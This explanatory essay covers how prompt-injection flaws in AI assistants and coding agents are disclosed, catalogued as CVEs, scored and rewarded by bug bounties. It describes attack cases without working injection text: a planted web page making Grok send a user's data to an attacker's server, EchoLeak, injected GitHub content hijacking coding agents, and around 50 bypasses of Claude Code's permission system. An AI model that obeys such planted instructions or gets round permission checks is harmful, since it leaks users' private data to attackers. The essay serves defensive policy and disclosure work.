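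Under the CVE Program's rules, a flaw can receive an identifier without a complete fix or the vendor's agreement. Version 4.0 of the rules, from August 2024, usually gives the vendor the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it must direct another organisation to assign the identifier. So somebody could have requested identifiers for Guan's findings once he had published them.

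Spring and colleagues used a thought experiment to consider a broader proposal, assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in machine-learning algorithms and trained models. They followed such a flaw from discovery to response and found that the CVE programme's written guidance would not need to change. The main benefit would be better communication with the people who run these systems, who may never hear about many of the attacks that researchers publish. However, an identifier normally implies that somebody is responsible for a fix, and many of these flaws have no known fix.

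A CVE identifier is much more useful if it covers one agent, up to a particular version, than if it covers prompt injection in general. A general identifier would apply to every assistant indefinitely and give administrators nothing to install. There is a precedent in MD5, an old cryptographic algorithm whose flaw has its own CVE identifier, but MD5's users could move to a better algorithm.

#### No version to name

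A vendor can change a hosted assistant's model, system prompt or filters without changing any version number that customers see. A vulnerability record could give dates instead, but customers can't check a date with a scanner. This problem barely applies to two of Guan's three agents, because the software that projects call from GitHub has versions.

Copilot is a harder case because GitHub runs the agent itself and considers the problem architectural, so there may be no fixed version to wait for. But this makes a public notice more important, because if the vendor won't remove the risk, customers have to reduce it themselves, for instance by not assigning issues written by strangers to the agent.

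#### No stable reproduction

A report can fail because the model behaves differently when the vendor tries the attack, as GitHub's first reply shows. Cattell and colleagues say that reports about machine-learning models must meet "statistical validity thresholds", since one bad output proves little. A researcher can report how many attempts succeeded, on which model and with what settings. That should meet the CVE rules' standard of reasonable evidence, even if the attack doesn't work every time.

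The surrounding software often also has a defect that anyone can reproduce. Gemini CLI's failure to apply its command limits did not depend on variation in the model's responses. Novee's researchers likewise blamed the software that manages the agents' tools and permissions more than the models. Most of the GitHub cases therefore seem to be application flaws, and even NVIDIA accepts identifiers for those.

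#### A catalogue full of variants

RyotaK says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system. If every new attack text received its own identifier, the catalogue would fill with variants of the same weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) cites a forecast by Jerry Gamblin of Cisco that the catalogue would gain 70,135 entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025.

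The CVE rules limit duplicate identifiers by giving separate ones only to flaws that can be fixed independently, so fifty phrasings of a prompt injection should share an identifier if one change would stop them all. If the assigner is unsure whether two flaws need separate fixes, it should use one identifier. Incomplete repairs are harder to classify. For example, if an attacker gets past Anthropic's block on a single tool, the assigner may treat the remaining weakness as a new vulnerability or keep the old identifier.

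At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming system and that a growing catalogue is no reason to panic. Only a small fraction of entries need urgent action. But somebody still has to check each report, and other participants complained of duplicates, false positives and findings that AI tools had invented. These problems are a good reason to demand evidence before assigning an identifier, but not to withhold one from a flaw that the vendor has confirmed and rated 9.4.

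#### The programme's guidance on AI

When the CVE Program's AI working group surveyed its members on which cases should receive identifiers, it got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when to assign them, with prompt injection as one of its main subjects, according to the CVE Board.

In guidance for a pilot involving frontier AI researchers, the CVE Program advises against assigning an identifier when the vulnerable set-up is unsupported or has no meaningful security relevance in practice. Anthropic could argue that its security reviewer never supported untrusted pull requests. This would be reasonable if only company staff could reach the tool, but open-source projects routinely accept changes from strangers, and a security reviewer would be most useful for checking those changes.

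Relevant entries are also difficult to find, because a search for the Common Weakness Enumeration's prompt injection label alone will miss some. According to the guidance for that label, reproduced by GCVE, indirect injection may belong under a different weakness. The flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools has the prompt injection label, but Google's advisory for Gemini CLI mentions prompt injection only in its text and has labels for command injection, poor input checking and exposed information. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of several AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, supply-chain problems and attacks on AI systems.

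### What a CVSS score leaves out

A CVSS score is calculated from the answers to a fixed set of questions about an attack. The 10.0 in Google's advisory uses version 3.1, which has eight questions. The assessors judged that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, with low complexity, no prior privileges and no action by the victim. They also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability would be high.

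None of the questions is about how often the attack succeeds, so an injection that works half the time could get the same score as one that works once in 200 attempts. The closest question is attack complexity, which is "high" if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and "low" otherwise. If the assessors had chosen "high" for Gemini CLI, the standard formula would have given 9.0 instead of 10.0.

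Attackers can retry, so a low success rate shouldn't turn a critical flaw into a minor one. But a team with two critical flaws and time to fix only one would still want to know how often attacks on each succeed.

The scores also depend heavily on who assesses the flaw. INCIBE lists the Gemini CLI flaw at 10.0 under version 4 of CVSS and 7.8 under version 3. Google's advisory scores it 10.0 under version 3, so the choice of version can't explain the gap between Google's 10.0 and INCIBE's 7.8. The assessors probably disagreed about the attack, or scored different parts of it, since the advisory covers two problems.

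Flaws in agents are also hard to score because much of the damage happens in other systems. The June flaw in the Claude Code Action could expose a project's keys and tokens, yet it scored only 5.3. The assessors recorded low harm to the vulnerable component and high harm to other systems, but harm to other systems tends to count for less in version 4. They also noted that the attack needed particular conditions. A project whose token can publish software to thousands of users might reasonably treat this flaw as far more serious than its score.

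Microsoft's severity classification for AI handles some of this better because it considers how the product uses a manipulated answer. OWASP has drafted a scoring system for agents that combines a CVSS score with features such as autonomy, tool access and memory. It treats unpredictable behaviour as increasing risk, which makes sense for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent, but it does not record how often a particular attack works. Vendors could publish an attack's success rate beside the ordinary CVSS score, along with the number of attempts and the model version, without waiting for a new scheme.

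## When researchers should tell the vendor, and when the public

A researcher who finds a way to make an assistant leak data has to decide whom to tell and when. There are three basic policies:

- Coordinated disclosure: the researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor time to act, and then publishes.
- Immediate full disclosure: the researcher publishes everything at once, so the vendor, users and attackers all learn of the flaw together.
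- Non-disclosure: the researcher never publishes, and may not even tell the vendor.

Coordinated disclosure is the norm for conventional software, usually with a deadline so that vendors can't stall forever. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero team gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix.

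The case for waiting has three premises:

1. a fix exists;
2. the vendor will make it within a reasonable time;
3. secrecy protects users until then.

### Whether the premises hold for prompt injection

Whether a fix exists depends on what the researcher has found. If the report identifies a way to leak data, the vendor can usually block it, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a recent example. Lockdown Mode restricts what ChatGPT can do, but a flaw in the preview of HTML pages let crafted content bypass the restrictions and leak chats. That flaw now has a patch. If the report shows only that a new wording makes the model follow a third party's instructions, the vendor usually has no comparably specific flaw to fix.

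Vendors have a mixed record of fixing reported flaws. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak in about four months, but Håkon Måløy's attack on Copilot in Word still worked 144 days after he reported it. Even when a researcher's example stops working, an outsider often can't tell whether the vendor has closed the attack route or only blocked that example.

Secrecy protects users only while attackers can't find the flaw themselves. Secrecy about prompt injection itself lasted only about four months, from Preamble's private report to OpenAI until Riley Goodside's public demonstration.

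In spring 2026, maintainers of open-source software argued on a mailing list about whether secrecy still works when anyone can search for flaws with AI tools. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any vulnerability a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such reports in secret. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026) objected that public reports help attackers and put maintainers under time pressure. Jacob Bachmeyer replied that secrecy has drawbacks too, including slower patches, and achieves nothing if a criminal runs the same tool. He suggested treating duplicate reports as a sign that a flaw is already half public.

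Bachmeyer's point was about ordinary software bugs, but it applies even more to the wording of an injection. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model as an attacker, and its first email often succeeded. The model had no researcher's example to copy, though it could see the assistant's system prompt. An unusual route, such as the shared service that connected ChatGPT accounts, is much harder to find by chance. Secrecy therefore seems most useful for flaws in the product around the model, which are also the ones a vendor can fix.

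Secrecy also harms users more with AI assistants than with most software. Someone who knows that an assistant leaks mail can disconnect the mailbox and keep using the assistant for other things, whereas people can rarely do much about an unpatched bug in a program they need.

### Bargury's case against private reports

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Michael Bargury argued in 2025 that private reporting can leave users worse off. His argument runs roughly as follows:

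1. Blocking one prompt does little, because another will turn up, often on the same day.
2. When a vendor calls the problem fixed, defenders relax, although an attacker who takes over the agent can still do anything its user can.
3. Every agent trades some safety for power, and organisations can't judge the trade without vivid examples of what can go wrong.
4. Researchers should therefore publish successful injections instead of treating each one as a secret vulnerability.

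He compares injections to malware. When researchers find a new malicious program, they publish its hash, a short fingerprint that helps other defenders recognise the file, rather than privately reporting every one to Microsoft or Apple. Nobody says that blocklisting one hash fixes malware.

The comparison with malware is weakest on publication. A hash identifies a malicious file without letting anyone rebuild it, but publishing the text of an injection gives readers the attack itself. A hash of the text would be nearly useless, because changing one word changes the hash. Malware is also usually in circulation by the time researchers share its hash. Bargury's advice therefore suits injections that criminals are already using, such as the phishing emails Barracuda analysed, better than those a researcher has just invented.

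The obvious objection to Bargury is that publication helps attackers. Many of the successful attacks in the Gray Swan competition worked more than once, so other attackers could benefit from copying them. But Google searched the public web and found no large-scale use of published methods, so publication may have done little harm so far.

Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by leaving the working injection text out of what they publish. A company deciding whether to connect an assistant to its files needs to know which product is affected, what data could leak and what it can switch off, but it doesn't need a working injection. Bargury's third premise is therefore a good reason to publish demonstrations, but a much weaker reason to publish the prompts used in them.

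Another reply is that closing one route of attack protects users, even if the model remains easy to fool. After May 2025 nobody could steal an organisation's data with EchoLeak, so attackers had to find another way in. Bargury partly accepts this, writing that vendors can make risky choices without realising it and that disclosures should be about "the agent's architecture, not a specific prompt".

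After that concession, the only dispute left is over reports that contain a prompt and nothing else. It is unclear how many of these there are, but if Joseph Thacker is right that most injections do damage only through something else the product allows, Bargury should accept private disclosure for most serious findings.

Bargury's worry about false security is still valid, but vendors could address it by describing their fixes accurately. A vendor could announce that it has closed one route and that the assistant may still follow planted text. The fix would then protect users from the known attack without suggesting that the problem is over.

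Researchers should probably report a specific attack route to the vendor privately, with a deadline, and discuss the general weakness openly. A new wording that exploits a known weakness rarely justifies months of secrecy, but researchers should still report it to the vendor, which can use it in training and testing.

### The Grok leak

In 2026 Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa AI found that a web page prepared by an attacker could make Grok leak a user's data. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page. Grok would then send the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and current conversation to a server the attacker controlled, without warning.

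The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* gives Utevsky's account of the disclosure. Adversa reported the attack to xAI, which makes Grok, on 3 June, both directly and through xAI's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix. Adversa followed up on 4 and 10 August and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August. Utevsky (2026) published the findings in *Zero-click Grok data theft* the next day, 78 days after the first report.

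The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that Adversa's attack worked in about 40 per cent of roughly 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent, but even 20 per cent is high for an attack that steals private conversations. According to the post, xAI had issued no patch, CVE identifier or public advisory.

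As a remedy, Utevsky recommends that the software around the model check any action that depends on material fetched from outside. When he tried the same method on Google's Gemini, it produced content the model normally refuses but did not steal data. According to The Register, he said Gemini lacked the connection to outside websites that the theft required. This supports the reply to Bargury about closing routes, since the method did much less damage in a product without that route. Utevsky's success rate against Gemini had also fallen sharply by August.

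The assumption that the vendor would act failed. xAI may have been working on a fix, and The AI Downside concedes that outsiders can't see how the company was handling the report. But Adversa had no date to wait for. More secrecy would have kept the method from some attackers, but Grok's users would have kept using it to summarise web pages without knowing the risk.

Adversa withheld the working attack text but explained the method in detail so that defenders could look for it. The explanation is useful to other vendors but less useful to Grok users, who can't add defences to a service that xAI runs. They mainly needed to know that asking Grok to read an unfamiliar page could expose the conversation. A short warning in June or July could have made this clear without explaining the method, though even that might have hinted to attackers where to look.

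By the usual deadlines, 78 days was a moderate wait, but it was much shorter than the time Varonis gave Microsoft to fix CoSnitch. Microsoft eventually shipped patches, but Copilot's users were exposed for eight months without a public warning. A vendor that keeps answering email can leave people at risk for longer than one that stops replying, so a researcher should set a deadline whether or not the vendor responds.

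Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes Johann Rehberger, who reported several prompt injection problems to xAI, Grok's maker, in 2024. The company closed them all as "Informational". Rehberger published because he thought people should know that attackers could manipulate Grok's answers and leak information.

Publicity seems to have worked faster in another case. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the coding tool Grok Build was uploading far more of its customers' code than it needed. Shortly after a researcher published this in July, the uploads appeared to stop without users updating the tool, and the company promised to delete the data. This was not prompt injection, and stopping an upload may be much easier than redesigning an agent. But publication also let developers who read about it replace any passwords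 and keys in the uploaded code, which they would not have known to do if the researcher had waited quietly for a fix.

### A flaw that several vendors share

Disclosure becomes harder when one attack works on several products. A researcher who publishes as soon as one vendor has a fix exposes the other vendors' users, but waiting for every vendor to fix the problem delays publication until the slowest one is done.

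Waiting to publish can leave users exposed, as Aonan Guan's attack on three coding agents shows. He published about five months after Anthropic paid him, and in the meantime projects that had pinned an old version of Anthropic's tool had no advisory to prompt them to update.

It can also be hard to work out whom to tell. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that companies often build models into products without the public knowing, so nobody has a full list of the vendors that a flaw affects. Many researchers report to only one developer, or to none.

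The article summarises a longer paper by 34 authors. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, make three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard flaw report, which describes the system, the flaw and how to reproduce it. For problems in a model's output, it should also state how often they occur.
- Providers should run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws, with legal protection for researchers who follow the rules.
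- A shared coordination centre should pass each report to everyone affected, and eventually to the public.

The coordination centre would help most with timing. For sensitive flaws, it would set the period before publication and handle vendors' requests for more time, so a single researcher would not have to negotiate with several companies at once. But Longpre and Appel do not describe any power for the centre to make a vendor fix a flaw. The centre would also have to decide what to do when one vendor is ready and another is not.

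#### FLARE-AI

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, turned part of this plan into a working system. They first compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security bodies and public databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. They found five main gaps:

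- Many AI researchers did not know where to report. Few had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC, and only three of the 12 systems let a reporter stay anonymous.
- The systems accept different things and classify them differently. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack, of which three are in scope for its reward programme.
- The forms range from seven fields at OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 at MITRE ATLAS. Most ask for the model's name but not its exact version or how the reporter reached it, which developers need in order to fix the problem.
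- There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.
- Few systems give guidance on reports where merely possessing the evidence may be a crime, chiefly child sexual abuse material.

The last gap has little to do with prompt injection, but the others affect it directly. An injection may work through a company's website but fail through its programming interface, so a report that names only the model can send the vendor's staff to the wrong product. Recipients also said they need to know whether the reporter has already published or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included this question.

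FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single report. The first questions are whether harm has already occurred, whether a malicious person could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI directs cases involving such material elsewhere. The answers determine which questions appear next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can fill in up to 30. The finished report is a file that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can keep it or send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI stores no central copy by default.

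This should save researchers a lot of work, but no one has yet measured whether it leads to faster fixes. The evidence so far comes mostly from sessions in which security researchers used early prototypes to report flaws they had already found. Sending one report to many recipients also means that more people know about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. And the Grok case suggests that better reports may not help when a vendor ignores them, since Adversa had no trouble finding xAI and had used two channels to reach it.

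CERT/CC already does much of what the proposed centre would do. It accepts reports about any vendor's system, allows anonymous reporting, and coordinates between organisations. Longpre and colleagues note that CERT/CC has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities, but that the AI field does not yet make full use of such coordinators. Because CERT/CC's form is for vulnerabilities, it may suit a report of a leaked mailbox better than the wider range of flaws that FLARE-AI accepts. If a prompt injection affects several assistants, an established coordinator could probably help sooner than a new institution.

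### What EU law requires of vendors

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and connected devices. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer is a company that markets a product under its own name. Researchers and others may report vulnerabilities voluntarily.

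The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a page on the reporting rules, gives these deadlines for an actively exploited vulnerability:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it;
- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report no later than 14 days after a corrective measure is available.

The manufacturer sends these reports through a single platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, what has happened and what they can do about it. If it doesn't tell them in time, the national team may do so. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the Act at €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

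None of these is a deadline for the fix. The 14 days start only once a corrective measure exists, so a manufacturer that never produced one would never face the deadline for the final report.

#### What counts as active exploitation

The legal definition, reproduced by Springlex (2026), requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited" the vulnerability in a system without its owner's permission. The Act's introductory text adds that vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory reporting. Even if the rules had been in force, EchoLeak, CoSnitch and the Grok leak would not have triggered the reporting duty on the known facts, because only researchers are known to have carried out the attacks.

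A phishing campaign such as the one Barracuda found would not necessarily trigger it either. The campaign shows that criminals sent injections, but the vendor would also need reliable evidence that an assistant had followed one.

The duty begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Jones Day explains that, under the Commission's guidance, this means having a reasonable degree of certainty after an initial assessment. The rule is sensible for most software but could work badly for attacks that leave few traces, as Varonis says CoSnitch did. A vendor with poor logs may never become aware of the exploitation, so it may never have to report it. Outsiders can help by reporting active exploitation to a national team, which must then inform the manufacturer without undue delay.

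Manufacturers must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, on the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, with a final report a month after the second notification. One of the Act's examples is an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers security updates. The attack on Cline in February 2026, in which a planted instruction led to an unauthorised release, came close to this. A manufacturer would probably have to report a similar attack on a commercial product today, even if the unauthorised version did little damage.

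Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a manufacturer need not report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026. But if it knew only about the vulnerability by then and learns of the exploitation later, it must report.

#### Whether a hosted assistant is in scope

The Act applies to products that people install or run on their own side, together with any remote processing the product needs in order to work. Software that runs on the vendor's servers and that people only visit through a browser is usually out of scope. Applied to AI assistants, the Act and the Commission's guidance of July 2026 suggest the following:

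| How people get the assistant | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Only through a website | Out of scope |
| As a phone or desktop app that depends on the vendor's own servers | App and servers in scope |
| As a browser extension | In scope |
| As a coding agent installed on a computer | In scope if supplied commercially |
| As an app that uses another company's independently developed cloud model | App in scope, the other company's cloud service generally not |

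Many assistants are available as both a website and an app, often running on the same servers. The guidance excludes a website unless it supports the functions of a product that is in scope. A vendor would therefore have a weak argument for not reporting an exploited flaw in those shared servers just because the known victims had used a browser. But the guidance is not binding, and a flaw only in the website could still fall outside the Act.

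A separate EU directive on network security covers medium-sized and large cloud providers, even when their hosted services fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may still publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers should also have a coordinated disclosure policy that lets them diagnose and repair a vulnerability before its details become public. The Act allows anonymous reports through the national teams, which could help a researcher who doesn't want to deal with a vendor directly. But its description of such a policy gives no date after which a researcher may publish, so a researcher whose vendor doesn't reply still has to choose one.

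## What bug bounty programmes pay for

A researcher who publishes too early may also lose a reward. Apple pays nothing for a flaw that becomes public before a fix is available. Google is less strict, requiring time to fix the problem but not trying to control what researchers disclose, because "we buy bugs, not silence" (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). Both conditions are awkward for prompt injection because the vendor and the researcher may disagree about when a fix is complete.

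### From a report to a payment

Suppose a researcher reports that a planted email made an assistant forward a private document to a stranger in 3 of 20 attempts. The programme's staff have to settle six things before they pay, and the 17 failed attempts make each of them harder:

- Scope is the range of products and problems that the programme covers. It may include attacks but exclude ordinary model mistakes. If the assistant sometimes misdirects mail anyway, the researcher needs to show that it does so more often when the planted email is present.
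- Eligibility covers the conditions that the report and its author must meet. Apple, for example, requires a flaw in one of its products to affect the latest public version. A vendor can change a hosted model without telling anyone, so a report may be out of date by the time staff read it.
- Proof is the evidence that the attack works. Brown and Jaycox write that even a clear report with a video is sometimes not enough for Google's staff to reproduce the problem. Staff then can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.
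- Severity is a rating of the possible harm. The assistant might forward a contract in one run and a lunch menu in the next, so staff have to choose between rating the worst result and rating the typical one.
- Duplicates are repeat reports of the same flaw, and programmes usually pay only the first reporter. In conventional software, staff can check whether two reports lead to the same mistake in the code. Two differently worded injections may have no such mistake to compare.
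- The reward usually depends on severity. GitHub's payment table has one sum for each severity level and no adjustment for how often an attack works.

### How often policies mention prompt injection

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for public policies on reporting flaws at 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research firm, and checked bounty platforms, search engines and each vendor's website. They found policies for 168 vendors, though some were little more than an email address. The other 96, or 36 per cent, had no public channel for reporting a flaw. About 40 per cent of the 264 ran a bug bounty, and another 16 per cent had a disclosure policy but offered no money.

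Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities or AI products in their policies. The researchers counted how often these policies put each type of problem in or out of scope:

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
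| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only 14 policies either accept or exclude prompt injection, so if one company changed its policy, the share that accept it would move by seven percentage points. The table also combines direct and indirect injection in one row, although a vendor could reasonably accept one and exclude the other.

No vendor excluded unauthorised access to data, but several excluded attacks by technique. A researcher who has made an assistant leak a mailbox could describe the result as unauthorised access or by the technique used, which supports Thacker's advice to name a report after the specific failure.

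#### Why vendors exclude AI problems

Piao and colleagues also collected the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI problems of any kind:

- eight vendors wanted more evidence of impact;
- seven regarded the problem as expected model behaviour;
- five objected that it could not be reproduced reliably;
- four considered the risk low;
- two argued that they could not patch it.

Some of these reasons justify excluding jailbreaks much better than they justify excluding indirect injection. Brown and Jaycox explain that Google left jailbreaks out of its 2023 programme partly because they typically affect only the user's own session. That can't justify excluding an attack whose victim is someone else. Their other two reasons were that duplicates are hard to identify and that a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks. Both also apply to the wording of injections, but they are weaker when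 a report identifies a specific route by which data can leak, because the vendor can close that route.

#### What the policies offered

The researchers found public reward information for AI vulnerabilities in only 33 programmes. Twenty of these used the same scale as for conventional vulnerabilities. Of the other 13, nine offered more for AI vulnerabilities than for most conventional ones of similar severity, and four offered less. None offered more for an AI vulnerability than its top reward for a conventional one. These are advertised rewards, so they don't show how generously staff rated actual reports.

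The data end in August 2025, and some of the rules have changed since. A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules in its policy but had patched a flaw that let an injection run code. Another 49 companies whose own rules didn't mention AI used platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, whose forms let researchers select an AI category. The rules of ten private programmes were not available to the study.

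The study's timeline of policy changes is less reliable than its counts. It dates a note by the software company Asana on "prompt injection" to 2020, two years before Willison gave the attack that name.

### The rules at OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

OpenAI has changed its position a good deal. When it opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, it directed reports about model safety to a separate form. It said such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the programme had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities by March 2026.

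On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty, which covers third-party prompt injection. An attack qualifies if, at least 50 per cent of the time, planted text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive data. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds.

A milder form of the earlier objection still applies. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that a qualifying problem must have clear recommended steps to fix it, and that OpenAI won't reward "requests for general product improvements". A report showing that an agent can be fooled might therefore be rejected, while one showing that the agent sends files to unknown addresses without asking would have a better chance. Researchers must also use their own test accounts as victims.

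Google's rules depend more on what the attack achieves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists rogue actions, theft of sensitive data and help with phishing among the problems that qualify under the programme Google opened in October 2025. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* quotes Google's examples, which include an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that has someone's email summarised and sent to the attacker.

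Google's phishing category could cover an attack like the one on Bunq, in which the bank's assistant showed customers a fraudulent message. OpenAI's rule on injection fits less well, because the assistant leaks nothing and the harmful action is showing the message.

The advertised maximums also differ. SecurityWeek gives Google's, and the journalist Tom Quinn reported the OpenAI figure when the Safety Bug Bounty opened:

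| Programme | Result of the attack | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Google, flagship products | Changes to a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Google, standard products | Changes to a victim's account or data | $15,000 |
| Google, flagship and standard products | Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 |
| Google, other products | Theft of sensitive data | $10,000 |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Harm through an agentic product | $7,500 |

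Gmail, Drive and the Gemini apps are among Google's flagship products. The $30,000 figure in headlines about Google probably includes bonuses. A single Google panel awards the highest sum available under either the abuse or the security table, so a researcher shouldn't lose money by choosing the wrong category.

The choice of programme may matter more at OpenAI, where the security programme paid up to $100,000 when the safety programme opened with a maximum of $7,500. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the two. An injection that exposes a conventional flaw, such as the shared service that connected ChatGPT accounts, could presumably earn much more than one that relies only on the model following injected instructions.

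Microsoft and Anthropic are among the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues found most supportive of AI reports. Microsoft changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to refine its criteria and prices. Under Microsoft's severity classification, an indirect injection that leaks another person's email should qualify.

Anthropic invited reports on any safety concern in its Claude models and expanded its bug bounty to find weaknesses in its safeguards. It paid a $100 bounty for a report of the attack on its GitHub security reviewer, so indirect injection can qualify. That amount gives researchers little idea of what a serious finding is worth.

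### Whether an attack should have to work half the time

An attack that works once in ten tries fails OpenAI's 50 per cent rule. But an attacker who sends it to 20 people would have two victims on average, and about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one.

The 88 per cent figure again depends on the outcomes being independent. If all 20 people have the same settings, the chance of at least one success may be lower, but the average number of victims would still be two.

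Adversa's attack on Grok, which succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, shows that the problem occurs in practice. An equally reliable attack on one of OpenAI's agents would fall below the threshold, even though it would be very dangerous to anyone who often asks the agent to read web pages.

The danger of an attack depends on how many people it can reach as well as how often it succeeds. An attacker can email thousands of strangers at almost no cost, while an attack that needs the victim to open a shared conversation reaches far fewer people. An email attack that succeeds 10 per cent of the time could easily do more harm than a shared-conversation attack that succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

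#### The case for a threshold

A success-rate threshold makes reports much quicker to check. If an attack works half the time, staff have a 97 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once in five runs, but if it works once in a hundred tries, they need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance. After five failed runs, they can reject a claimed 50 per cent success rate with some confidence, but they have almost no evidence against a claimed rate of 1 per cent.

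Fixes are also easier to test when the attack works reliably. Suppose the vendor changes the product, then runs the attack ten times and it fails every time. If the attack still worked half the time, that result would occur only about once in a thousand tests. If it still worked 10 per cent of the time, the result would occur in about 35 per cent of tests, so the vendor could easily believe it had fixed the flaw when it hadn't.

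Researchers benefit too, because a published minimum success rate is a clearer target than a vague demand for reliability. Someone whose attack works 10 per cent of the time may be able to improve it before reporting it, although this delays the report and leaves users exposed for longer.

#### How the rule could work better

A 50 per cent success threshold is unreliable when tested with only a few runs. In ten runs, an attack that really works 40 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of succeeding at least five times, and so appearing to pass. An attack that really works 60 per cent of the time has about a 17 per cent chance of appearing to fail. With 100 runs, the chance that the 40 per cent attack appears to pass drops to about 3 per cent. A fair rule should therefore state the number of runs, the product version and the settings.

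The assistant usually runs on the vendor's servers, so staff could also confirm an attack that rarely succeeds by looking up the researcher's successful attempts in the logs, without having to repeat them. Brown and Jaycox wrote in 2024 that Google would explore safe ways to collect the data needed to reproduce such reports while protecting users' privacy. Privacy should be a smaller obstacle when the researcher has used only test accounts and agrees to the check.

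The threshold seems reasonable for deciding which reports get a quick review and a standard payment. But it is a poor reason to refuse a report when the attack steals private data, the researcher has records of several successes, and the attacker could try it on many people. OpenAI considers other dangerous flaws case by case if they fall outside its listed categories, but third-party injection falls within one. OpenAI could extend the exception to well-documented injections that work less than half the time.

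### Leaked or invented data

Reproduction was also the obstacle for a ChatGPT report that OpenAI first rejected and later paid for. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) gives his own account of the case, based on messages on Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties. He writes that he was using ChatGPT normally when it produced what looked like another person's medical information.

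Reviewers closed his first report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. They marked a related report as a duplicate. After he filed another urgent report, OpenAI reopened the matter and told him that a broader internal review had confirmed the underlying problem, which "occurred only in narrow conditions". It rated the report P1, the top priority, and paid him $2,000.

A language model can invent a convincing medical record. A reader can't tell an invented record from a stolen one by its style, and running the same prompt again may not produce a record at all. Only someone with access to the vendor's records can check whether the details belong to a real user.

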